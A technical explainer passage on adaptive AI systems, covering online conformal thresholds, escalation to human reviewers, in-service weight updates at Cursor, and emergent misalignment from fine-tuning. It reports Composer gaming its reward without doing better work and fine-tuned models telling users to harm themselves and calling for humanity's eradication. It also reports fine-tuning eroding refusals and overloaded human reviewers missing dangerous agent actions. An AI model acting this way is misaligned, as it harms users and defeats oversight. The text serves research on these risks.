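The guarantee needs no assumption about the claims or the quality of the model, because α stays within fixed bounds. When α is below 0, the rule makes q infinite and keeps both answers, so no error is possible and α rises. When α is above 1, the rule keeps neither answer, so every claim counts as an error and α falls. A single step changes α by less than η, so α always lies between −η and 1 + η.

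Adding up the updates over T claims gives

final α = α₁ + η × (T × target − number of errors)

where α₁ is the starting value. Dividing by Tη and rearranging gives

average error − target = (α₁ − final α) / (Tη)

Because the final α lies between −η and 1 + η, the gap between average error and target is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη)

With α₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 0.091 after 1,000 claims and 0.0091 after 10,000. For a target of 10 per cent, the average error after 1,000 claims therefore lies between 0.9 and 19.1 per cent.

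The limit on excess errors is much tighter than this range suggests. Too many errors push α down, and it can fall only from 0.1 to −0.01. After 1,000 claims, the average error rate can therefore exceed the target by at most 0.11/10, so it is at most 11.1 per cent. The 0.091 limit applies when the system makes fewer errors than intended.

A larger η tightens the bound but makes the cut-off jumpier:

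| η | Bound after 1,000 claims | Bound after 10,000 claims | α after two errors in a row, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 0.0181 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.0091 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | −0.080 |

In the last row, two unlucky errors send at least the next eight claims to humans, however clear those claims are. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments and found that a much smaller value made the method behave like a fixed threshold.

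One of their tests replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting a range for the vote total in each of about 3,000 counties, in order of time zone. The ranges were supposed to contain the true total 90 per cent of the time. With a fixed threshold, the success rate dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the adaptive threshold kept it near 90 per cent throughout. Another test predicted the volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive threshold did well on all 12, though the four in the main results are ones on which the fixed threshold clearly failed.

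### What a correct average leaves out

A rule can meet the target and still be useless. If it kept both answers for nine claims in ten and neither for the tenth, its error rate would be exactly 10 per cent, but it would never decide a claim. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, found a milder form of this problem with frozen language models. They compared several ways of weighting past prompts when setting a risk threshold. They proved that the long-run bound is the same for any weighting, and in their experiments every online method reached the target. An auditor who checks only the long-run average therefore cannot tell a good weighting from a bad one.

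The rule also corrects for too few errors. During an easy period, α keeps rising until errors reappear, and a sudden change in the claims then does more harm. With η = 0.01, at most 12 errors can occur in a row before every claim goes to a human if α starts at 0.1, compared with 56 if it starts at 0.5. An insurer that wants 10 per cent as a ceiling could cap α at 0.1, which is a simple parameter envelope. The limit on excess errors would still hold, because a cap can only lower α, but humans would review more claims.

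In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) applied the same update directly to decisions. The adjustable number sets how boldly a system acts, and a loss between 0 and 1 replaces the error. The guarantee holds if some setting is cautious enough to bring the average loss within the target after a limited number of steps. Even when the average is well within the target, a serious failure can still occur. The researchers simulated a robot crossing a crowded area, using the recorded movements of real pedestrians. The controller adjusted the weight on avoiding people, aiming for an average distance of at least 2 metres between the robot and the nearest person.

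At the lowest adaptation rate tested, the average distance was 3.3 metres, and the robot still collided with someone. At three higher rates it had no collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to draw zones around the pedestrians' predicted positions took 25 to 27 seconds and also collided. All of these runs used one video, so they illustrate that average safety doesn't guarantee safety at every moment better than they show which rate is safe.

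A threshold can respond faster to a run of errors if its updates also use the history of errors. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) adapts the three terms of the PID controller. The proportional term raises the threshold q after an error and lowers it otherwise, which avoids the infinite and empty prediction sets that adjusting α can produce. If all scores lie between −b and b, the average error over T steps is within (b + η)/(Tη) of the target, where η is the step size. The integral term responds to the running total of past errors. A second model that forecasts the next scores replaces the usual derivative term.

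One test of the method used forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. US health officials used a forecast whose ranges should have contained the true number 80 per cent of the time. Over ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21, these ranges missed it eight times and the PID version's ranges three times. Much of the improvement came from the second model, which learned from errors in other states. This version therefore adapts much more than one number, and a reviewer would have to examine the second model too. Designers also have to choose the controller's settings. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers so that the result depends less on any one choice.

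### When one group bears the errors

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 claims concern common illnesses and 1,000 concern rare ones. If the system makes errors on 5 per cent of the common claims and 55 per cent of the rare ones, it makes 450 plus 550 errors, exactly 10 per cent of the total. The update uses only the sequence of errors, not whose claims they were. If the two kinds of claim arrive well mixed, the average error rate looks right every month as well as over the year.

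The insurer could run a separate α for each group, which would give each group its own guarantee, but the bound would shrink more slowly for groups with fewer claims. After 10,000 claims, the bound for the rare illnesses would still be 0.091, because only 1,000 of the claims belong to that group. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) extends the guarantee to groups that overlap, such as women and people over 70. With either method, someone has to name the groups in advance.

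Separate thresholds can work worse than a common one when groups are small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that, in predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses, a common method gave ranges that contained the true value too rarely for 44 per cent of high-risk subgroups. Calibrating each subgroup separately raised that share to 71 per cent, and one rare subgroup's range shrank to as little as a fifth of the reference width.

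Group thresholds worked better in a test on language models, though these were also set in advance. According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold exceeded its risk limit in 31 to 39 per cent of trials when the mix of questions became harder, while group thresholds kept risk at or near the limit. In one comparison, thresholds for each combination of subject and difficulty cut the average risk from 0.070 to 0.018, but also cut the share of questions answered from 85 to 48 per cent.

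### Learning only from accepted cases

All these updates depend on finding out whether each decision was an error. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that their method assumes the true answer arrives at every step. Lenders do not get this information for every decision, because they observe repayment or default only if they make the loan, as Wei explains in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). Researchers call this censored feedback, or selective labels.

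Suppose a loan is worth making if the risk of default is below 10 per cent. Applicants with credit scores from 600 to 650 default 6 per cent of the time, but a small early sample suggested 15 per cent, so the lender sets its cut-off at 650. All its new repayment data then come from people above 650, and the estimate of 15 per cent never changes. If the sample had instead understated the risk of a group that defaults too often, the lender would have made the loans, seen the losses and raised the cut-off. Because the outcomes of rejected applicants are censored, meaning the lender never observes them, it can correct mistakes that lose it money but not mistakes that wrongly exclude people. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) shows that whole groups of applicants can be shut out in this way, and that the harm is hard to detect because the data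 contain no trace of it.

Counting every rejection as "no error" keeps the update running, but the target then limits defaults as a share of all applicants rather than approved loans. A target of 5 per cent allows 50 defaults among 1,000 applicants. If the lender approves only 250 of them, 50 defaults would be 20 per cent of its loans.

Controlling the error rate among accepted cases is harder. Kotte (2026) proved in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that if conditions may change in any way, a system that sees outcomes only for the answers it gives cannot guarantee that its error rate will always stay within the limit, unless it answers nothing. While the system is not answering, it gets no evidence of whether conditions have become worse, so its next answers may all be wrong.

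One remedy is randomised exploration, in which the lender approves a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) gives the matching update for α. If p is the probability of seeing the outcome of a given case, then

next α = present α + (η/p) × (target − error)

when the outcome arrives, and α stays the same when it does not. Dividing by p makes each observed case stand in for similar cases that went unobserved, so the average movement of α is the same as with full information. The formula fails if p is zero, which is what an ordinary cut-off makes it for everyone on the wrong side.

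Exploration makes the threshold noisier. If the lender approves 5 per cent of the applicants below the cut-off, each of their outcomes counts 20 times. With η at 0.01 and a target of 0.1, a single error among them lowers α by 0.18, so the lender needs a much smaller η and has to wait longer for the average to settle. The lender also makes loans that it expects to go bad, which can hurt the borrowers too. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) suggests offering some of these applicants a smaller loan, which gives weaker evidence at a lower cost. Chien and colleagues also consider recourse, which gives rejected applicants a way to change the decision. Those who succeed add new outcomes to the data.

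### Thresholds for language-model agents

Like the lender, a chatbot that can decline to answer gets incomplete feedback, because users can rate only the answers it gives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a threshold that adjusts in response to a thumbs up or down. The language model answers if its confidence reaches the threshold and otherwise replies "I don't know". The paper calculates the error rate only over the answers given, so the system cannot lower it simply by declining more questions.

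Their system explores by drawing each threshold at random from a grid, gradually favouring those that have done well. One rating provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.7 gets a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let the same answer through. The expected number of errors beyond the target grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. A hundred times as many questions therefore bring the average error rate about ten times closer to the target, compared with a hundred times closer under the bound for adaptive conformal inference. The square-root bound is compatible with Kotte's result because it allows the error rate to exceed the target early on.

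*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds at all times with high probability. This is possible because an automatic verifier checks every output, including those the system decides not to act on. The method is therefore better suited to tasks such as programming or mathematics, where a program can often check the result, than to open-ended advice.

Whatever its threshold, a weak model can meet an error limit only by declining many questions. Kotte shows that if a model is wrong on a share μ (mu) of all questions, it must decline at least (μ − r)/(1 − r) of them to keep the error rate among the answers it gives within a limit r. For a limit of 10 per cent, a model that is wrong 24 per cent of the time must decline at least 15.6 per cent of questions, and one that is wrong 42 per cent of the time must decline at least 35.6 per cent.

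When a system sends difficult cases to a human, it doesn't see the outcomes of the cases it decides alone. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, therefore also send the human some cases in which the model is confident, chosen based on what the system can learn from them. Their system limits the probability of error at every step, which is a stronger guarantee than limiting the long-run average. For this guarantee, they assume that cases arrive independently from one unchanging distribution and that the human is always right. On four datasets, the system needed 25 to 81 per cent fewer human decisions than the alternatives. It adjusts its cut-off and also learns to correct the model's outputs.

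The simpler rule, adaptive conformal inference, also depends on the assumption that humans are right. When errors pile up, it sends every case to a human, and its proof counts each of those cases as free of error. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. Lowering the threshold for escalating an AI agent's actions gives the reviewer more to check, and the reviewer then misses more of the dangerous ones. The simulation uses 125 labelled actions and no real reviewers, but it shows how sending every case to a human could stop being safe when the system relies on it most.

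An error target also leaves out the cost of errors and reviews. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the cheapest threshold from these costs. The agent should act alone if its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. If a review costs $5 and an error $50, the threshold is 0.9. An agent that overestimates its accuracy will act alone too often, even with the right threshold.

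Moving the cut-off does not help when the score is the wrong basis for the decision. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents on simulated household tasks and tried each available action from the same point partway through. Among cases with a predicted risk of failure above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46 per cent, and giving up was best in 48 per cent because the expert would have helped too little to justify the handover. The two kinds of case were mixed together across the whole range of scores, so no cut-off could separate them.

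They then trained a controller on the results of intervening, and tested it on 300 new tasks against a threshold on predicted failure. The controller handed over to a stronger model in 35 per cent of tasks, compared with 48 per cent for the threshold, and succeeded in 45 per cent, compared with 37 per cent. The gain was small on two reasoning benchmarks. In the household tasks, though, the main obstacle was the score, which an adaptive threshold does not change.

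## Neural network weights that keep learning in service

An adaptive threshold does not change the score, so a system that needs to improve the score has to change the network that computes it. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. Training usually adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error and then makes that change. Some deployed systems continue this process while they work, from a drone that adjusts 12 numbers to a coding assistant whose developer adjusts every weight several times a day.

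### Twelve coefficients over a frozen network

The force of the wind on a drone depends on the wind and also on the drone's own speed and tilt. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, separated the two influences. They trained a neural network in advance and froze it. In flight, the network turns the drone's motion into 12 force patterns, φ₁ to φ₁₂, and the drone adapts only the coefficients that mix them:

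estimated force = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a₁₂φ₁₂

This amounts to adapting the last layer of a network, which likewise mixes what the earlier layers produce.

The training data came from only 12 minutes of flight, two minutes in each of six winds up to 22 km/h (6.1 m/s). The training algorithm used least squares to find the best coefficients for part of the data from one wind. It then adjusted the network so that the same coefficients also predicted the force in another part of that data. Meanwhile, it trained a second network to predict the wind from the patterns, and adjusted the first network to make those predictions less accurate. This moved information about the particular wind into the coefficients, which the drone can change.

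Fifty times a second, the onboard computer estimates the wind force from the drone's motion, revises the coefficients, and subtracts the predicted force from its command. For a single coefficient, the update rule is

a' = −δa + (Pφ/R)(y − φa) + Pφs

Here y is the measured force, so the middle term corrects the prediction error, as the estimator in a self-tuning controller does. The last term responds to s, a combination of position and velocity error, much as the model reference rule responds to a mismatch. The first term pulls the coefficient back towards zero at the rate δ. R allows for noise, and P measures uncertainty:

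P' = −2δP + Q − P²φ²/R

Q is how quickly the wind is likely to change. In the earlier self-tuning example, P kept growing during quiet periods. Here P cannot exceed Q/(2δ), so a long calm flight does not make the drone overreact to the next reading.

O'Connell and colleagues proved that the position error shrinks exponentially to within a bound around zero, without requiring persistent excitation. The bound grows with the sensor noise, how fast the wind changes, and the misfit between the network's patterns and the true force. The proof takes the frozen network as given, so the theorem still holds if the network's patterns describe the air badly, but the bound is then large.

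The table gives the mean position error in centimetres as the drone flew a figure of eight 2.5 metres wide in a wind tunnel.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gains with an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI, which estimates the disturbing force directly | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
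| Neural-Fly's update rule without the learned network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with a network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly did best in every wind, including winds up to twice as strong as any in its training data. Its mean error was 7.5 centimetres outdoors, in a gentle breeze and with satellite positioning. None of the six controllers combined the learned network with frozen coefficients, so the table shows the network's contribution more clearly than that of continued adaptation.

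Other designs adjust weights deeper in the network. Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, used a network of about 10,000 weights to predict how a drone will move. They identified the few directions in each layer in which the weights act most strongly and let the drone re-mix only those by adjusting a total of 100 numbers. Setting all 100 to zero restores the original network exactly. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on recovery from actuator faults, presents an adaptive law that updates one selected layer and a proof that the tracking error stays within a limit. The proof assumes that the layer has some ideal setting, an assumption adaptive control also makes about simpler structures.

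O'Connell and colleagues advise against adapting a whole network in flight because it is too slow for a loop running about 100 times a second and could produce unpredictable outputs that make the aircraft unstable.

### Weights that change with each input

In test-time training, a model takes one or more small training steps on each input before or while it answers. The input comes without a correct answer to train on, so the system creates a task from the input itself, such as predicting a hidden part of a text or image. It adjusts some of the weights to do this task better, then answers with the adjusted weights. Afterwards it either restores the original weights or keeps the new ones for the next input.

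A single weight w is enough to show the difference. Suppose that the model predicts a value v from a cue k as w × k, and after each example applies

new w = w + η(v − wk)k

Suppose w starts at 0, η is 0.5, and a document pairs the cue 1 with the value 2 three times. The weight goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. If the next document uses the same pairing, a model that keeps its weight starts with an error of 0.25, compared with 2 after a reset. If the next document pairs the cue with −2, the starting error is 3.75 without a reset and 2 with one.

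Resetting the weights after each document throws away useful learning, but it also stops one document from affecting the answers about another and keeps errors from building up over months. Between resets, the weights act as memory, and to reconstruct them an investigator needs a record of the inputs only since the last reset.

Changes to a model's weights need not alter the software that its developer distributes. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that update their own weights in sequence while the distributed file stays the same. An inspector who compared the installed file with the approved one would find them identical, although the weights in use depended on what the model had read.

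### Learning from users' responses

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published accounts of two models it trains on the behaviour of its users. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Too many wrong suggestions distract programmers. GitHub's Copilot reportedly used a separate filter to withhold any suggestion scoring below 15 per cent. Cursor instead changed the weights of the model itself, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

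They use reinforcement learning. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion brings an average reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to show a suggestion only if p is above 25 per cent. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

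The update rule, called a policy gradient, moves each weight in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward. In a model with one weight that currently shows half of its possible suggestions, an accepted suggestion raises the weight by 0.375η and a rejected one lowers it by 0.125η, where η is the step size. One acceptance offsets three rejections, so the weight stays level when users accept one suggestion in four. The method requires some randomness in what the model shows, just as a lender has to approve some applicants below its cut-off to learn whether they would repay.

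The calculation is valid only for data that the current weights produced. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next step, and one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

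The second model, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
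4. It runs the new version through a set of automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the version to users.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users at the same time. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor's announcement gives no margins of error. Cursor also acknowledges that Composer learned ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. It discovered one of them by monitoring how often the model edited code.

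Composer is a borderline case between adaptation and retraining. Each version is tested before release and its weights stay fixed in use, so by the definitions used so far this is retraining. But a five-hour cycle allows up to about 1,750 versions a year, too many for people to examine one by one. A standing procedure turns operating data into new weights, as an update rule does, and the automated tests are the only step that an ordinary adaptive system lacks. The account of Tab includes no such tests between rounds, which puts Tab closer to adaptation.

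The tests can miss a gradual decline if they compare each version only with the last. If each version is allowed to be, say, 0.1 per cent worse than the last on some measure, a hundred releases could lower that measure by almost 10 per cent in three weeks without one failed test. Comparing every version with a fixed, approved one would prevent this for anything the tests measure.

Researchers are working on similar cycles for other language models. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes drawing lessons from records of a model's use, training them into the weights and redeploying the model to collect new records. A single message from a user may justify several changes that apply in different circumstances, or no lasting change at all. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) presents a method that tries to limit each change to the circumstances the feedback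 supports.

### Freezing the model and adapting what surrounds it

Many agent systems leave the language model unchanged and adapt its harness, the software that assembles its instructions, runs its tools and determines when a task is finished. Huawei's *openJiuwen* (2026) is a harness for coding agents. During a task, it changes which information the model receives, which error messages it passes on, and when it stops. After a task, it can store lessons for later tasks. It scored 82.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, but that score reflects the fixed and adaptive parts together. In Eslami and Yu's scheme, most of these changes affect the system's memory and information, while its parameters stay the same.

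Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, propose a stricter procedure in which an organisation writes down what the agent must do, adjusts prompts, tool settings or a small external controller around the frozen model, and accepts a revision only if it meets criteria set beforehand. *Organized Plasticity for Cost-Bounded Continual Adaptation* likewise keeps the main model fixed and makes lasting changes only to other components, such as those that clean up the input or choose which routine to run. In a small test on moving images, this approach achieved a better balance of accuracy and cost.

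An adaptive harness can do harm even when the model is frozen. Liu and colleagues tested GUARD, a method that accepts an edit to the harness only if its gains on a set of visible tasks outweigh its new failures. On 236 test tasks, average accuracy was 65.81 per cent with the original harness, 66.46 per cent with GUARD, and 56.11 per cent when the system always adopted the best-scoring candidate. GUARD's gain is too small to mean much, because in another study they cite, an agent's result switched between pass and fail on a median of 13 per cent of tasks even when nothing had changed between runs.

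### How much a fixed architecture rules out

An engineer who tries ten values for each of three gains has 1,000 settings to simulate, which a computer can do overnight. With ten values each, twelve coefficients give a trillion settings, and 100 adjustable numbers give more settings than there are atoms in the visible universe. Judging restraint by this count can make a system seem more or less restrained than it is.

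Neural-Fly's estimated force is a weighted sum, so one short formula gives the largest correction across all trillion settings. If every coefficient stays between −b and b, the largest correction along one axis for any given motion is b times the sum of the absolute values of the 12 patterns along that axis. A reviewer can compare this limit with the force the rotors can produce. Altawaitan and Atanasov's 100 numbers act inside the network, before its fixed nonlinear functions, so no similarly simple sum gives their largest effect.

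Conversely, a single parameter can produce an enormous range of behaviour. For example, an alarm might go off whenever sin(θx) is positive, where x is a sensor reading and θ is the only adjustable number in a fixed formula. For suitably spaced readings, every pattern of alarms and silences has a value of θ that produces it. How tightly a controller family restricts behaviour therefore depends on how varied the behaviour within it is, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to that.

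A large network with a fixed structure can represent a very wide range of functions. O'Connell and colleagues proved that their structure, given enough neurons, can approximate any analytic function (a broad class of smooth functions) to any desired precision. This is reassuring about the network's ability to describe the wind, but if all its weights could change in service, the architecture would exclude almost no smooth response to the drone's motion. Composer 2.5, a later release from Cursor, has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

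A language model's architecture limits how much text the model can read at once and how much computation goes into each token, and the model can act on the world only through the tools its operators connect. Within those limits, the same architecture can produce helpful or sabotaged code, depending on its weights. The practical question is whether ordinary updates can move a model from acceptable weights to harmful ones.

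### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

The best evidence on this concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment (journal version 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary programming requests paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Models fine-tuned on matched control data did not show the effect.

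Most later studies measure it in the original way. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the misaligned share of answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

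Domingues and colleagues criticise this method because it often uses fewer than ten questions, its results depend on the judge and the cut-offs, and it can mistake a general loss of ability for misalignment. They built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and excluded test items from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused the effect, rather than the questions or fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, but the team trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance may explain some of these differences.

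Training very few adjustable numbers can be enough to produce emergent misalignment. Researchers often fine-tune through a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that changes the effect of a large grid of weights while the original weights stay frozen. A grid of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million weights. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind, adds the product of one column and one row, so 10,000 adjustable numbers modify the whole grid. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work that produced emergent misalignment with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers, in models as small as half a billion parameters.

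Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter on a model with 14 billion parameters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. Forty examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They conclude that the effect is real but depends heavily on superficial features of the data.

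Adjusting the training schedule has not solved the problem. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better aligned elsewhere, but found no strong example. Kaczér and colleagues mention other research that offers a possible reason, which is that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in only one field.

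All of these are fine-tuning studies, not observations of systems that learn in service. The researchers chose the data, usually thousands of examples of one kind of bad answer, and trained the models on them in a single block. Feedback from real users is more mixed, and a company such as Cursor tests each version before release. The studies therefore do not show how often live updates would cause broad misbehaviour. They do show that ordinary gradient descent can produce it within a fixed architecture. Updates in service often use the same method, and Domingues and colleagues also list studies that produced the effect through reinforcement learning.

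The studies also give a reason to test models outside the field of the new data. The damage appears there, so a coding assistant could pass coding tests and still give dangerous medical advice. Tests built from harmful requests can miss the damage too. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on one widely used set of these requests, because misaligned models mainly gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

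### What new learning overwrites

An update can also do harm by erasing something useful. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1), it correctly gives 2. In new data, the input (1, 0) should give 3. Gradient descent on the new data raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone, because w₂ has no effect on the output when x₂ is 0. The model then gives 4 for the old input. Weights of 3 and −1 would have been right for both cases, but an update computed only from the new data doesn't take the old case into account.

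Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is a practical problem at Bosch, where models that predict when machines need maintenance must learn new product configurations while older ones stay in production. The machines generate so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often impossible. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) covers 25 configurations over five years. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration.

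Updates can erase a language model's safety training. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which further fine-tuning weakened these refusals, sometimes even when the data were entirely benign. The results with benign data are more relevant to live learning than the insecure-code experiment, because most of the data a product collects from its users are benign.

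Forgetting may also explain part of emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the internal structures that earlier safety training created. Others think the bad examples strengthen a "misaligned persona" already present in the model. Kaczér and colleagues note that benign fine-tuning can also cause broad misalignment, though far less than fine-tuning on malicious data does. Erosion would account for some misalignment from benign data, but the large difference suggests that forgetting is not the whole explanation.

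### Small adapters, distance limits and resets

Defenders of live learning can answer that a designer can confine updates to a small adapter, keep the model close to a trusted version, and reset it if something goes wrong. Some of these measures help more than others.

The rank-1 experiments show that an adapter's small size offers little protection on its own. A language model can already produce many kinds of text, and a small change in the right place is enough to alter which kind it tends to produce. Neural-Fly's 12 coefficients limit the drone's behaviour because they can only scale known force patterns, but there is no comparable limit on the effects of a language model's adapter.

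A distance limit addresses behaviour more directly. The usual form adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × D(updated model, reference model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the reference model refuses a request 99 per cent of the time. An update that lowers this to 90 per cent gives a divergence of 0.14. Lowering a refusal rate from 50 to 41 per cent, also a drop of nine percentage points, gives only 0.016. The penalty therefore gives the strongest protection to behaviour that was nearly certain in the reference model.

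Measuring how far the model's outputs change matters because, if broad misalignment requires less weight movement than narrow misalignment, a limit on weight movement alone could block the narrow change and allow the broad one.

Kaczér and colleagues found that the KL penalty was effective against emergent misalignment but hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required the model to behave very differently from before. The penalty would also hinder a model that must adapt to a large change in its work. The researchers got better overall results by mixing ordinary, well-answered questions into the training data. They chose questions for which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability to the good answers than an aligned model did. Randomly chosen questions worked less well and made the model's answers less coherent.

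Neither defence is permanent. Kaczér and colleagues cite work where misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty. Domingues and colleagues point to cases where a remedy only hid the problem, and models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues from the training data.

Resets are more dependable, provided that someone has kept the original weights. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) compared removable adapters with direct changes to a model's weights. Removing the adapter restored the original behaviour to within rounding error, while the directly altered model still differed from the original after an attempted reset. A saved copy of the original weights can also restore a directly altered model exactly, so the advantage of an adapter is that the original weights are always available.

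A developer still has to notice that the weights need to be reset. A reset removes useful learning along with harmful learning, and it cannot take back advice or code that the model has already produced. It also leaves the update rule unchanged, so similar data can produce similar weights again.

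## How adaptation makes a stable system unstable

When a system adapts only one gain, we can trace every step by which an update rule turns it from stable to unstable, which nobody can do with the billions of weights in a language model. The rule θ' = gx² brings the deviation to zero if nothing outside disturbs the plant and the controller acts without delay, but real plants have both disturbances and delays.

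### A gain that keeps rising

Take the plant with a = 0, where a deviation neither grows nor shrinks by itself. Add a constant disturbance of 1, like a steady wind, and a delay of 0.1 seconds between measuring x and acting on it:

x' = −θ × (x 0.1 seconds earlier) + 1

The adaptation rate g is 10, and the gain θ starts at 4. If the gain stayed at 4, the deviation x would settle at 0.25, where the controller's push, θx, equals 1 and cancels the disturbance. It could not settle at zero, because this controller pushes only when there is a deviation.

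The update rule responds to the remaining deviation by raising the gain. At first the gain rises by about 16 per cent a second, while x settles in well under a second, so x is always close to 1/θ. Putting 1/θ in place of x in the update rule gives

θ' = 10/θ²

Multiplying both sides by 3θ² gives 3θ²θ' = 30. The left side is the rate of change of θ³, so θ³ grows by 30 every second from its starting value of 4³, or 64:

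θ³ = 64 + 30t

The delay determines how high the gain can go before the loop becomes unstable. At the limit, x swings in a wave that neither grows nor fades. The wave's rate of change peaks a quarter of a cycle before the wave itself. The controller's push, which opposes x, peaks at the same moment if the delay is a quarter of a cycle. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the wave's angular frequency is then π/(2 × 0.1), or 15.7 radians per second. For a wave of height 1, the rate of change peaks at 15.7 and the push peaks at θ, so the wave sustains itself when the gain θ is 15.7.

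The cube of 15.7 is about 3,876. Subtracting 64 and dividing by 30 gives 127 seconds.

| Time (seconds) | Gain θ | Deviation 1/θ | Longest delay the loop tolerates at this gain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
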